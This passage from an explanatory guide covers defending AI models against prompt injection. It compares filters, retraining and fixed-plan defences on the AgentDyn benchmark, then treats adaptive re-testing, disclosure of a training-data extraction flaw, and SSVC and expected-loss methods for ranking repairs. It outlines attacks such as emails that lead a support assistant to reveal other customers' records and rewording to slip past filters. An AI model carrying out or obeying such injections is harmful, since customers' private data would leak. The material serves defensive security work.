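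A *filter* is a separate program that scans the model's input for attacks or its output for harmful content. It is quick to add and doesn't require access to the model. It inconveniences customers when it blocks legitimate messages, such as "please ignore my last email". Attackers can reword their text until it passes, and if the filter is itself a language model, injected instructions may work on the filter too.

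*Retraining* uses examples of attacks to teach a model to resist them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that this made Gemini harder to attack without a noticeable loss on other tasks. This is Google DeepMind's assessment of its own model, and the paper says that retraining is clearly not enough alone because nobody can list every possible attack. A company that rents its model usually has to wait for the provider to retrain it. If the developer has published the weights, retraining doesn't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

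*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on 60 tasks involving shopping, software projects and daily life, with 560 attack cases. Every task required the agent to change its plan along the way and to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request to log in. The table gives the results for eight agents, all of which used GPT-4o except the retrained one, which used a version of Meta's Llama 3.3.

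| Defence | Method | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Tool Filter | Removes tools that seem unnecessary at the start | 8% | 5% | 4% |
| Progent | Checks each tool call against rules | 7% | 6% | 2% |
| CaMeL | Turns the user's request into a fixed program | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan, then checks any departure from it | 30% | 27% | 1% |
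| PIGuard | Filter | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| PromptGuard2 | Filter | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| Meta SecAlign | Retraining | 55% | 53% | 9% |

CaMeL's perfect security is worthless here because the agent completes no tasks. On AgentDojo, by contrast, it completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, while processing nearly three times as much text, according to figures that Narisetty and colleagues collected. It does better there largely because only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, so a fixed program can do most of them.

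A company should therefore choose a defence based on what its product does. The support assistant nearly always looks up the sender's account and writes a reply, so a fixed sequence of steps might suit it well. A fixed sequence would limit a shopping agent far more, because the agent has to adapt to what each website requires.

Of the filters, PIGuard treated helpful instructions as attacks, while PromptGuard2 missed many attacks and discarded a tool's entire output when it did detect one. Meta SecAlign looks like the best compromise, but it improved on the same Llama model without retraining mostly in usefulness. The original model completed only 10% of the tasks. Attacks against it succeeded 12% of the time, and retraining reduced that by only about three percentage points. Li and colleagues also describe their attacks as relatively weak, and Nasr and colleagues broke Meta SecAlign and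 other defences with adaptive attacks.

### Monitoring, withdrawal and acceptance

*Monitoring* can limit how many attacks succeed after the first, but it doesn't stop the first. If the company suspends any sender whose email triggers a lookup of someone else's account, a fraudster gets one attempt per email address instead of thousands. Monitoring takes staff time and requires storing customers' messages, and some honest senders lose access. A monitor can also raise the alarm too late, as when UK AISI detected its agents' behaviour three days after it began. According to Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025), the NCSC still considers logging and detection essential because prevention is imperfect.

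If the remaining risk is still too high, the company can *withdraw the feature*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC's view that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Full withdrawal removes the whole benefit for customers, but a partial withdrawal is often possible. For example, the assistant could draft replies for staff to send, or answer only general questions. The evidence for withdrawal is mostly logical, since nobody can attack a feature that no longer runs. It fails if an old version stays online, or if overworked staff start pasting customers' emails into a public chatbot.

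The last option is to *accept the risk*. The product doesn't change, so a named person should record the decision, the reasons for it, and what would prompt a review. A new tool or a more capable model can make an old decision wrong, as happened with UK AISI's decision to allow its agents internet access. The customers whose addresses might leak also share the risk with the company, though they had no part in the decision.

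These repairs work best together. For the support assistant, engineers could first restrict the lookup tool and outgoing mail, then add monitoring. A filter might reduce the number of attacks that reach the model, but the security of customers' records shouldn't depend on it.

### Making an attack cost more than it yields

Microsoft aims to raise the cost of attacks, and retraining the support assistant could do this. Suppose each email to the assistant costs a fraudster 10 cents, mostly for the stolen account number, and each customer record sells for $5. If 3% of emails succeed, a record costs the fraudster about $3.33, so the attack is profitable. If retraining cuts the rate to 0.3%, a record costs about $33 and the attack loses money.

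A repair can therefore be worthwhile even if it leaves the flaw in place. But the advantage disappears if the fraudster can make each attempt for one cent, because a record then costs $3.33 again. Automation and cheaper account numbers would both lower the cost of an attempt. For the same reason, Shi and colleagues concentrate on attacks that work in many situations. Someone who develops such an attack can use it against many people at little extra cost, and anyone who reads about it can copy it for free.

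The calculation also assumes that attackers want money. A violent former partner looking for one person's address might send emails for weeks, although no criminal would pay much for that record. A government can spend more on an operation than the stolen data would ever sell for. Some people who put injections on web pages seem to have done it as a prank, and they may enjoy the effort. The company can't use the price of a record to predict when these attackers will give up, so it has to estimate what they are able to do.

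Laws can deter attacks by threatening punishment, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note, but mainly attacks by people whom the police can identify and reach. Making attacks harder or riskier doesn't help when a person in distress gets dangerous advice from a chatbot without trying to break it. In that case, the developer has to make the bad answer itself less likely.

Bullwinkel and colleagues expect prompt injection to follow the same course as the buffer overflow, an old flaw in which excess data overwrites a program's memory. Layered defences and safer designs have made buffer overflows much less of a problem without eliminating them. Their expectation seems reasonable for attacks that misuse tools, where ordinary code can block the action. It is less convincing for harmful text, because the model's answer is itself the harm and there may be no later action to block.

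### Testing the repair

After a repair, testers should first repeat the original attack under the original conditions. For the support assistant, that means sending the same 40 emails five times each. If engineers restricted the lookup tool, every attempt should fail, and a single success means the repair is faulty. If the provider retrained the model, 200 failures are encouraging, but the attack could still succeed about 1.5% of the time.

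The original attack is also the easiest to block. Li and colleagues ran their main comparison on slightly older models because developers had probably trained many newer ones on widely used attack templates. A model can learn to refuse a familiar text and remain vulnerable to the same idea in other words. The testers should therefore try variants, such as other languages, attachments and quoted replies, as well as other routes to the same customer record.

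Next, the testers make an *adaptive attempt*, using their knowledge of how the repair works to try to get around it. This step is necessary because Nasr and colleagues found that many defences that stop fixed attacks fail against adaptive ones. What the testers try should depend on the repair. They would look for wording that a filter misses, or for a harmful action that a rule in ordinary code permits. For the restricted lookup tool, which relies on such a rule, they might try to forge a customer's email address.

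The testers should also run normal tasks before and after the repair, including honest requests that resemble attacks. For the support assistant, these might include a question about a relative's order or a forwarded message with instructions from a courier. A fall in completed tasks is a drawback of the repair. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that repairs may also create new risks, and suggest that attackers and defenders work together continually instead of stopping after one round.

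Finally, the company should *repeat the tests after each model update*. Google DeepMind runs its adaptive attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Shi and colleagues found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, so an upgrade can undo a repair. The company could use a small set of attacks for routine updates and bring back human testers for major ones. The restriction on the lookup tool needs less retesting when only the model changes, because ordinary code enforces it.

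### Disclosure when many products share a flaw

Coordinated disclosure is more complicated when the flaw is in a model, because other developers' models may share it, and it can be hard to know which ones do.

According to *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), researchers discovered on July 11, 2023 that they could make a model behind ChatGPT output text it had memorised in training. They told OpenAI on August 30 and allowed 90 days before publication. The attack hadn't worked on any other commercial model they tested, so at the time they thought it was specific to the ChatGPT model and had no obvious reason to warn Google privately.

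The flaw later turned up in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that the model abandoned its task and produced other text in 44% of 3,750 outputs, but only 0.35% of that text, measured in word fragments, was an exact copy of training data. The paper describes the attack as prohibitively expensive, since an attacker would get little real data and struggle to tell which parts were real. It also reports the same kind of breakdown in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not in GPT-5-mini. The researchers did not try to extract data from either model.

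Sinha and colleagues suggest that better coordination might have prevented the repetition. That may be true, but the first paper was already public when Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, so the company could have tested for the flaw without a private warning. Recording the class of flaw separately from each instance would help, because OpenAI's patch closed one instance and every developer still needed to test new models for the class.

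Sinha and colleagues also recommend longer disclosure timelines and coordination among more parties. Retraining a model can take longer than changing a few lines of code, and companies that build products on the model also need time to adjust. But a longer delay leaves users exposed to a flaw they don't know about, and the flaw is more likely to leak when more people know about it.

Deciding whether to disclose the details of a flaw is harder for models with published weights, because people may keep running old copies for years. Disclosing them helps attackers exploit those copies, but operators need the details to add compensating controls. If a flaw has no complete fix, it may make more sense to base the disclosure deadline on how long those controls take to add than to wait for a patch that might never come.

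If the company bought the support assistant's lookup tool, it should report the missing account check to the supplier, which can then warn its other customers. If the testers found an injection that worked unusually well on the model, they should send it to the model's provider. Nobody would learn anything new from a general warning about prompt injection.

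## Deciding which findings to pay to fix

Once a company has tested its AI products, rated the findings and searched its logs for attacks, it will probably have more repairs to make than it can afford. It should consider both theoretical risk and operational exposure when choosing which ones to pay for.

### Risk against exposure

A table with two rows and two columns is a quick way to sort a long list.

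| | Low exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|
| High theoretical risk | Add cheap controls that keep exposure low, improve detection, and write down what would reopen the decision | Repair now, or switch the feature off until the repair is ready, and check whether anyone has already used the flaw |
| Low theoretical risk | Accept the risk and look again when the product changes | Repair if the small losses add up to more than the repair costs, and otherwise keep counting them |

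The MOVEit flaw was high in both risk and exposure once criminals started using it. Adversarial suffixes against commercial models are usually high in risk but low in exposure, and handwritten jailbreaks that produce rude jokes are the reverse. An internal assistant that can be prompted by staff to reveal its system prompt is low in both.

The check for earlier use matters because a patch generally doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside the system. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* reports that CISA made this point when it changed its patching rules for federal agencies in June 2026.

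A flaw is hardest to classify when outsiders can easily reach it but, as far as the company knows, have never tried to use it. The support assistant's disclosure of customer records is an example. The company should treat such a flaw as highly exposed until it has shown that its logs would reveal an attack.

Security teams usually judge exposure by whether a machine accepts connections from the internet. For prompt injection, a better test is who can write something the model will read, as EchoLeak showed.

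The table doesn't include repair costs or define "high" and "low". It is good enough for deciding which findings to look at first, but not how much to spend on them.

### A decision tree for urgency

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) gives firmer definitions. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, proposed it as an alternative to CVSS. The assessor answers a few questions, each answer leads to the next branch of a tree, and the last branch ends in an action instead of a score. CISA (2022) published its own version for governments and critical infrastructure, with four questions:

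- *Exploitation*: is there no evidence of attacks, a public proof of concept, or reliable evidence that attackers are using the flaw?
- *Automatable*: can an attacker reliably automate every step from finding targets to exploiting them?
- *Technical impact*: does the attacker get partial or total control of the vulnerable component, or of the information in it?
- *Mission and well-being*: is the effect on essential work and on people low, medium or high?

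Track, the least urgent outcome, means repairing the flaw on the normal schedule. Track* means the same schedule with closer monitoring. Attend means repairing the flaw sooner than normal and involving supervisors. Act means repairing it as soon as possible and involving both supervisors and leadership.

For the support assistant, the assessor might find no attacks in the logs but still record a public proof of concept, because CISA counts a well-known method of exploitation as one, and prompt injection is well known. If account numbers run in sequence, a script could send the emails, so the flaw is automatable. The assessor might rate the impact as partial, because each successful attack reveals one record. If the effect on the company's work and its customers is medium, the outcome is Track, and one confirmed attack would raise it to Attend.

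Microsoft's Critical rating for the same finding, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether anyone is attacking. Exposure strongly influences the result of CISA's tree. Of the 36 possible combinations of answers, 18 lead to Track, four to Track*, ten to Attend and four to Act. All four Act combinations require active exploitation.

CISA's definition of partial impact suits AI unusually well. It includes attacks that give total control only occasionally, provided that the attacker can't reasonably make enough attempts to succeed. An injection that takes over an agent 1% of the time would therefore count as partial if the company blocks a sender after one suspicious email, but as total if the sender can try 300 times.

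The tree suits AI less well when evidence is missing, because it has no "unknown" answer. The assessor has to choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events, and CISA warns that this needs reliable historical evidence, which hardly exists for attacks on AI assistants. An exploitation answer of "none" might mean that there have been no attacks or that nobody has looked for them. CISA asks assessors to record the date of this answer, and the company could add a note on how likely an attack would be to show up in its logs.

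CISA's version also includes a question about the missions of public bodies, so a private company may prefer the tree in CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* for "deployers", the organisations that install and run software. This tree replaces technical impact with system exposure, which can be small, controlled or open, and its outcomes range from Defer to Immediate. Email servers count as open. Exposure counts as controlled only if any safeguard reliably interrupts attacks, so a filter that catches most injections probably wouldn't qualify. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* encourages organisations to adapt the process but advises against changing the questions, definitions or possible answers.

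A decision tree with four outcomes can't put findings in a detailed order. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) applied SSVC to 659 vulnerability records in a model of the Ukrainian power network that attackers disrupted in 2015. SSVC put 621 of them in Track and only two in Act. This helps in deciding what to do this week, but not in choosing among the 621.

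A company might want a language model to answer the SSVC questions. Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Prompting the Priorities* with four models and 384 known flaws. Three of the models overstated the urgency more often than they got it right, though all four are now well behind current models. When Mansour Bahar and Wazan ran a check on nine known software flaws, the models they used reproduced every official SSVC answer for only one flaw. Some of the answers had probably changed since the original assessments, and questions about an organisation's own mission are hard to answer from a public description of a flaw.

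### Expected loss

The tree doesn't take account of what a repair costs. CISA recommends recording how difficult a repair is, but this doesn't change the priority. To decide whether a repair is worth its price, the company can estimate the *expected loss*, the average loss per year if nothing changes:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × success rate × loss per success

A fix is worth paying for if it prevents more loss in a year than it costs per year. To estimate that loss, the company has to count attempts in the same unit the testers used to measure success. If they measured success per email, a fraudster who sends 500 emails has made 500 attempts.

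For some flaws, the first successful attack does nearly all the damage. The company can then multiply the chance of a successful attack during the year by the loss. For a flaw with a CVE, the 30-day EPSS forecast isn't the company's own chance of being attacked, even when extended to a year. Hellsten and colleagues show how to extend it by assuming that it stays constant and using the same formula as for repeated attempts, which turns a score of 3% into about 31%.

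SSVC is better when there are hundreds of findings, when the company has little idea how often attacks happen, or when money is a poor measure of the harm. Expected loss is better for choosing among a few expensive repairs, if the company can roughly estimate the number of attempts. A company could use both by putting every finding through the SSVC decision tree and calculating expected loss only for expensive repairs.

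Another possibility is to combine several scores into one. Hellsten and colleagues suggest multiplying the CVSS score by a number for the SSVC outcome and then by 1 plus the EPSS probability. They call the formula an unvalidated heuristic. The result is also in points, which a manager can't compare with the price of a filter.

The separate scores also don't agree well enough to stand in for one another. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) compared CVSS, SSVC, EPSS and an academic scheme called the Exploitability Index on 600 Microsoft flaws. Only five flaws were in the top 100 under all four schemes, according to Hellsten and colleagues' summary. A company that switched schemes would mostly fix different flaws first.

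### Three findings and one budget

The figures in this example are invented. A company has three findings:

- *Finding A* is a jailbreak that makes a public chatbot write offensive text. Each success costs the company about $50, mostly in staff time to deal with complaints.
- *Finding B* is an injection through email that makes an assistant leak customer data. Suppose the assistant needs such broad access to do its job that engineers can't simply restrict a tool.
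- *Finding C* is an exposed software endpoint, an address on the internet where a program accepts requests without checking who sent them, much like the first Langflow flaw.

| | A: offensive text | B: data leak | C: exposed endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 2,400 | Unknown | Not needed |
| Chance of success | 40% per attempt | 2% per attempt | 30% per year |
| Loss per success | $50 | $400,000 | $1.5 million |
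| Expected yearly loss | $48,000 | $8,000 per attempt | $450,000 |
| Repair and its yearly cost | Filter, $60,000 | Human approval, $80,000 | Software fix, $10,000 |
| Share of loss prevented | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| Yearly loss prevented | $24,000 | $7,200 per attempt | $427,500 |

The filter for A costs $60,000 and prevents $24,000 of losses, so it would leave the company $36,000 worse off. Even a perfect filter at this price would lose money, because A causes less than $60,000 of losses in total.

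The fix for C costs so little compared with the loss that it would pay for itself even if the yearly chance of an attack were only 0.7%, rather than the estimated 30%. Making the estimate more precise would therefore be a waste of time.

Whether finding B is worth paying to fix depends on the number of attempts a year. Approval costs $80,000 a year, or about 220 hours of checking a month at $30 an hour. Each attempt has an expected loss of $8,000, and approval prevents 90% of that, or $7,200, so approval breaks even at about 11 attempts a year.

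If the company ranked the findings by attack success rate alone, A would come first, with a rate of 40% compared with 2% for B. C might not be on the list if the testers only sent prompts. A company with $60,000 to spend would then put all of it into the filter and prevent $24,000 of losses, when $10,000 spent elsewhere would have prevented $427,500. Ranking by loss per success would correctly put C first, but it would also put B ahead of A without showing whether B's repair is worth buying.

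How far down the list a company should go depends partly on its size. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) distinguishes efficiency, the share of repairs that fix flaws attackers use, from coverage, the share of those flaws that get repaired. Organisations with small budgets may prefer efficiency, while larger ones may accept some wasted repairs to get more coverage. A small company might reasonably repair only C. A large one might also pay for the approval step for B while it is still unsure about the attempts.

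### What quiet logs can settle

Suppose the company searched six months of logs for attempts to exploit B and found none. By the same reasoning as for a test with no successes, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about three attempts in six months, or six a year. That is below the break-even point of 11, so approval doesn't look worth paying for.

This assumes that every attempt shows up in the logs. If only half do, the bound doubles to 12 a year.

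| Share of attempts the logs reveal | 95% upper bound per year | Loss that approval would prevent at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | $43,200 |
| 80% | 7.5 | $54,000 |
| 50% | 12 | $86,400 |
| 20% | 30 | $216,000 |

The bound crosses the break-even point when detection falls to about 54%. Detection has to be above that level for the company to conclude from its empty logs, with 95% confidence, that there are too few attempts to justify the approval step. The decision therefore depends on the quality of detection.

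An upper bound of 12 doesn't mean that 12 attempts a year are likely. If that were the true rate and half of the attempts appeared in the logs, the company would have only a 5% chance of seeing none in six months. Buying the approval step on this evidence means paying to guard against a rate that is possible but not expected. That may be sensible if a $400,000 loss would put the company out of business, but wasteful if the company could survive it.

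It would be cheaper to measure detection first. The red team could send 50 disguised attacks to the assistant without telling the people who search the logs. If they find 45, detection is about 90% and the bound is below 7. If they find 20, it is about 40% and the bound is 15. The testers should write some of the attacks to avoid the search, because real attempts missing from the logs are probably of that kind. Waiting would also lower the bound. After another six clean months, it would fall to 6 even with 50% detection, provided that attackers hadn't changed their habits.

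A more serious weakness is that the calculation treats attempts as separate events that arrive at a steady rate, but a fraudster who finds the assistant will probably send many emails in one week. Suppose a campaign consists of 100 emails, and the company loses $400,000 once if any of them succeeds. At 2% per email, the campaign has an 87% chance of success. Approval lowers those chances to 0.2% per email and 18% per campaign. This prevents about $274,000 of expected loss per campaign, so approval pays for itself if there is one campaign every three and a half years.

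Six months of clean logs can't rule that out. Even with perfect detection, the company would need more than ten years of them to show with 95% confidence that campaigns are rarer than this. So the logs are good evidence against regular attempts but very weak evidence against an occasional determined attacker. To judge the risk from that kind of attacker, the company has to rely more on what it knows about who would want the data.

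### Objections to ranking by observed attacks

Outside data is also incomplete, so it can't fully make up for poor logs. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) gathered 3,756 pieces of dated evidence that attackers had exploited particular flaws. Of these, 2,401 were catalogue listings, which show when a maintainer published an entry, not when the attacks began. Only 875 were first detections by a decoy system or similar sensor. Both kinds of source could easily miss a fraudster who targets one company's assistant.

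The company can partly answer this objection by using ranges instead of single figures. For B, it might put the success rate between 1% and 4%, the loss between $100,000 and $1 million, and the share of attacks that reviewers catch between 60% and 90%. The break-even point could then be from about 2 to 133 attempts a year. This is much less precise than the single figure of 11, but the ranges show which estimate to work on. The loss varies by a factor of ten and the success rate by only four, so an afternoon with the company's lawyers and insurers may be more useful than another thousand test emails.

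Ranges don't help if the whole situation changes, and attackers can change faster than an annual budget. Another study, summarised by Hellsten and colleagues, followed EPSS scores for 360 days. An average of 677 flaws changed score each day, and scores rose more than three times as often as they fell. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 order that created KEV, cited research in which attackers had used fewer than 4% of known flaws, but had used half of those within two days of disclosure. VulnCheck's median of 80 days in 2026 is much longer, partly because the two sources count different flaws, but a yearly review would be too slow in either case.

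Forecasts of exploitation are of limited help in deciding what to fix. Koscinski and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of the exploited flaws they followed had an EPSS score above 50% before CISA added them to KEV. A company that waited for a score that high would have acted too late on most of them.

A better answer is to attach *review triggers* to every decision not to repair, which are events that reopen the decision without waiting for the next budget. For B, they could include the first confirmed attempt, a public demonstration against a similar assistant, a new model version, or a new tool. If a new tool raised the loss per success to $1 million, the break-even point would fall from 11 attempts a year to between four and five, and the company could no longer reject the approval step even with perfect detection. A repair can also be a trigger, since criminals who find C closed may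 turn to B.

Expected loss is less useful for comparing rare catastrophes with routine losses. Suppose a fourth finding has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $500 million loss. Its expected loss is $50,000 a year, almost the same as A's. But the company can cover A's losses every year from its ordinary budget, whereas a $500 million loss would bankrupt it. The probability is also close to a guess, because the company can't feasibly run enough tests or collect enough months of logs to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000, and the higher figure would make the expected loss $500,000.

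SSVC handles such cases better than the average does. In CISA's tree, a flaw that could irreversibly harm the public always rates "high" for mission and well-being. If attackers could automate the attack, the outcome is at least Attend, even if nobody has tried it. But if they couldn't automate it and there is no public method, the outcome is only Track or Track*. An attack that a skilled person carries out by hand on one hospital might get this low a rating.

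The company should therefore set minimum safeguards before it ranks its findings. It might require a clinician's approval before any agent changes a patient's dose, whatever the logs contain. Minimum safeguards should also cover harms that the law forbids. If an image generator produces sexual images of children, the company may not decide whether to add a filter by comparing its price with the expected losses. Minimum safeguards have to be few and specific, because a company that applies them to half of its findings has gone back to choosing repairs by severity alone.

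Finally, these figures count only the company's losses. The $50 for A covers staff time but not the harm to the person who received the abuse. The filter would prevent 480 successes a year, so it would pay for itself if each one did $125 of harm. If each success also does at least $75 of harm to the recipient, the filter is worth buying for society but still not for the company. The gap could be much wider for B, because a customer whose address reaches a violent former partner may suffer far more than the company pays to send out a notice.

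The simplest remedy is to do the calculation twice, once with the company's own costs and once with everyone's, and to have a named manager explain any decision that depends on leaving out other people's costs. The figure for everyone's costs will be rough, and some harms have no sensible price. The safety categories in CERT/CC's trees avoid prices by describing harms to people directly, including emotional harm serious enough to need counselling and financial losses that people can't easily absorb. They also treat a single death as critical, whereas CISA's guide reserves its highest category of physical harm to people for when several deaths are likely. A company that copies CISA's version should lower that threshold.

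However, the method does not force a company to act on the second calculation. If a company gains by ignoring other people's losses, only laws, contracts or lost customers are likely to change what it fixes.

### Whether exposure data has changed repairs

The best published case comes from conventional software. Before CISA ordered agencies in June 2026 to prioritise repairs by risk, it analysed the vulnerabilities at one large federal agency. Only 1% needed repair within three days under the new rules, and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. CISA expects this to free up time for the urgent repairs.

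This shows how exposure data would redirect staff effort, but not whether it has saved money. The agencies have 180 days from June 10, 2026 to meet the new deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for approving cloud services, is making matching rules compulsory by December 7. It is too early to know whether these requirements have reduced break-ins.

Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"* (2026) reports that the rules concentrate on systems that face the internet and allow slower fixes inside the network, where CISA says attackers mostly rely on valid passwords and badly configured systems. An internal AI assistant that reads outside email could have a later deadline, even though any stranger can send it instructions.

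Older evidence suggests that organisations repair flaws faster once they know that attackers use them. The Record reports that Bitsight, a network-scanning company, found a median repair time of 174 days for flaws on KEV and about three and a half times as long for others. In SC Media's *Federal network vulnerabilities curbed by CISA KEV catalog*, a CISA official says that federal agencies repaired KEV flaws 36 days sooner than other flaws.

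But a KEV listing is more than exposure data. Federal agencies had a legal duty to repair listed flaws, and CISA lists a flaw only if there are clear instructions for repairing it, as *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) explains. Flaws without a good patch stay off the list and also take longer to repair, which would widen the gap in repair times between listed and unlisted flaws even if nobody read the list. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) says there is little data on how orders to repair flaws have affected organisations.

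Knowing about attacks doesn't guarantee a repair either. Organisations fully repaired only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon figures that CyberScoop quotes. The median time for a full repair rose to 43 days.

All of these cases involve conventional flaws, and they measure time or the number of repairs, not spending. None shows a company spending more or less on fixing a jailbreak or a prompt injection because of what it found in its logs. A company could document such a case quite easily. For each finding, it would record which repair it would pay for based on the test results alone, then check the exposure data and record its final decision and the difference in cost.
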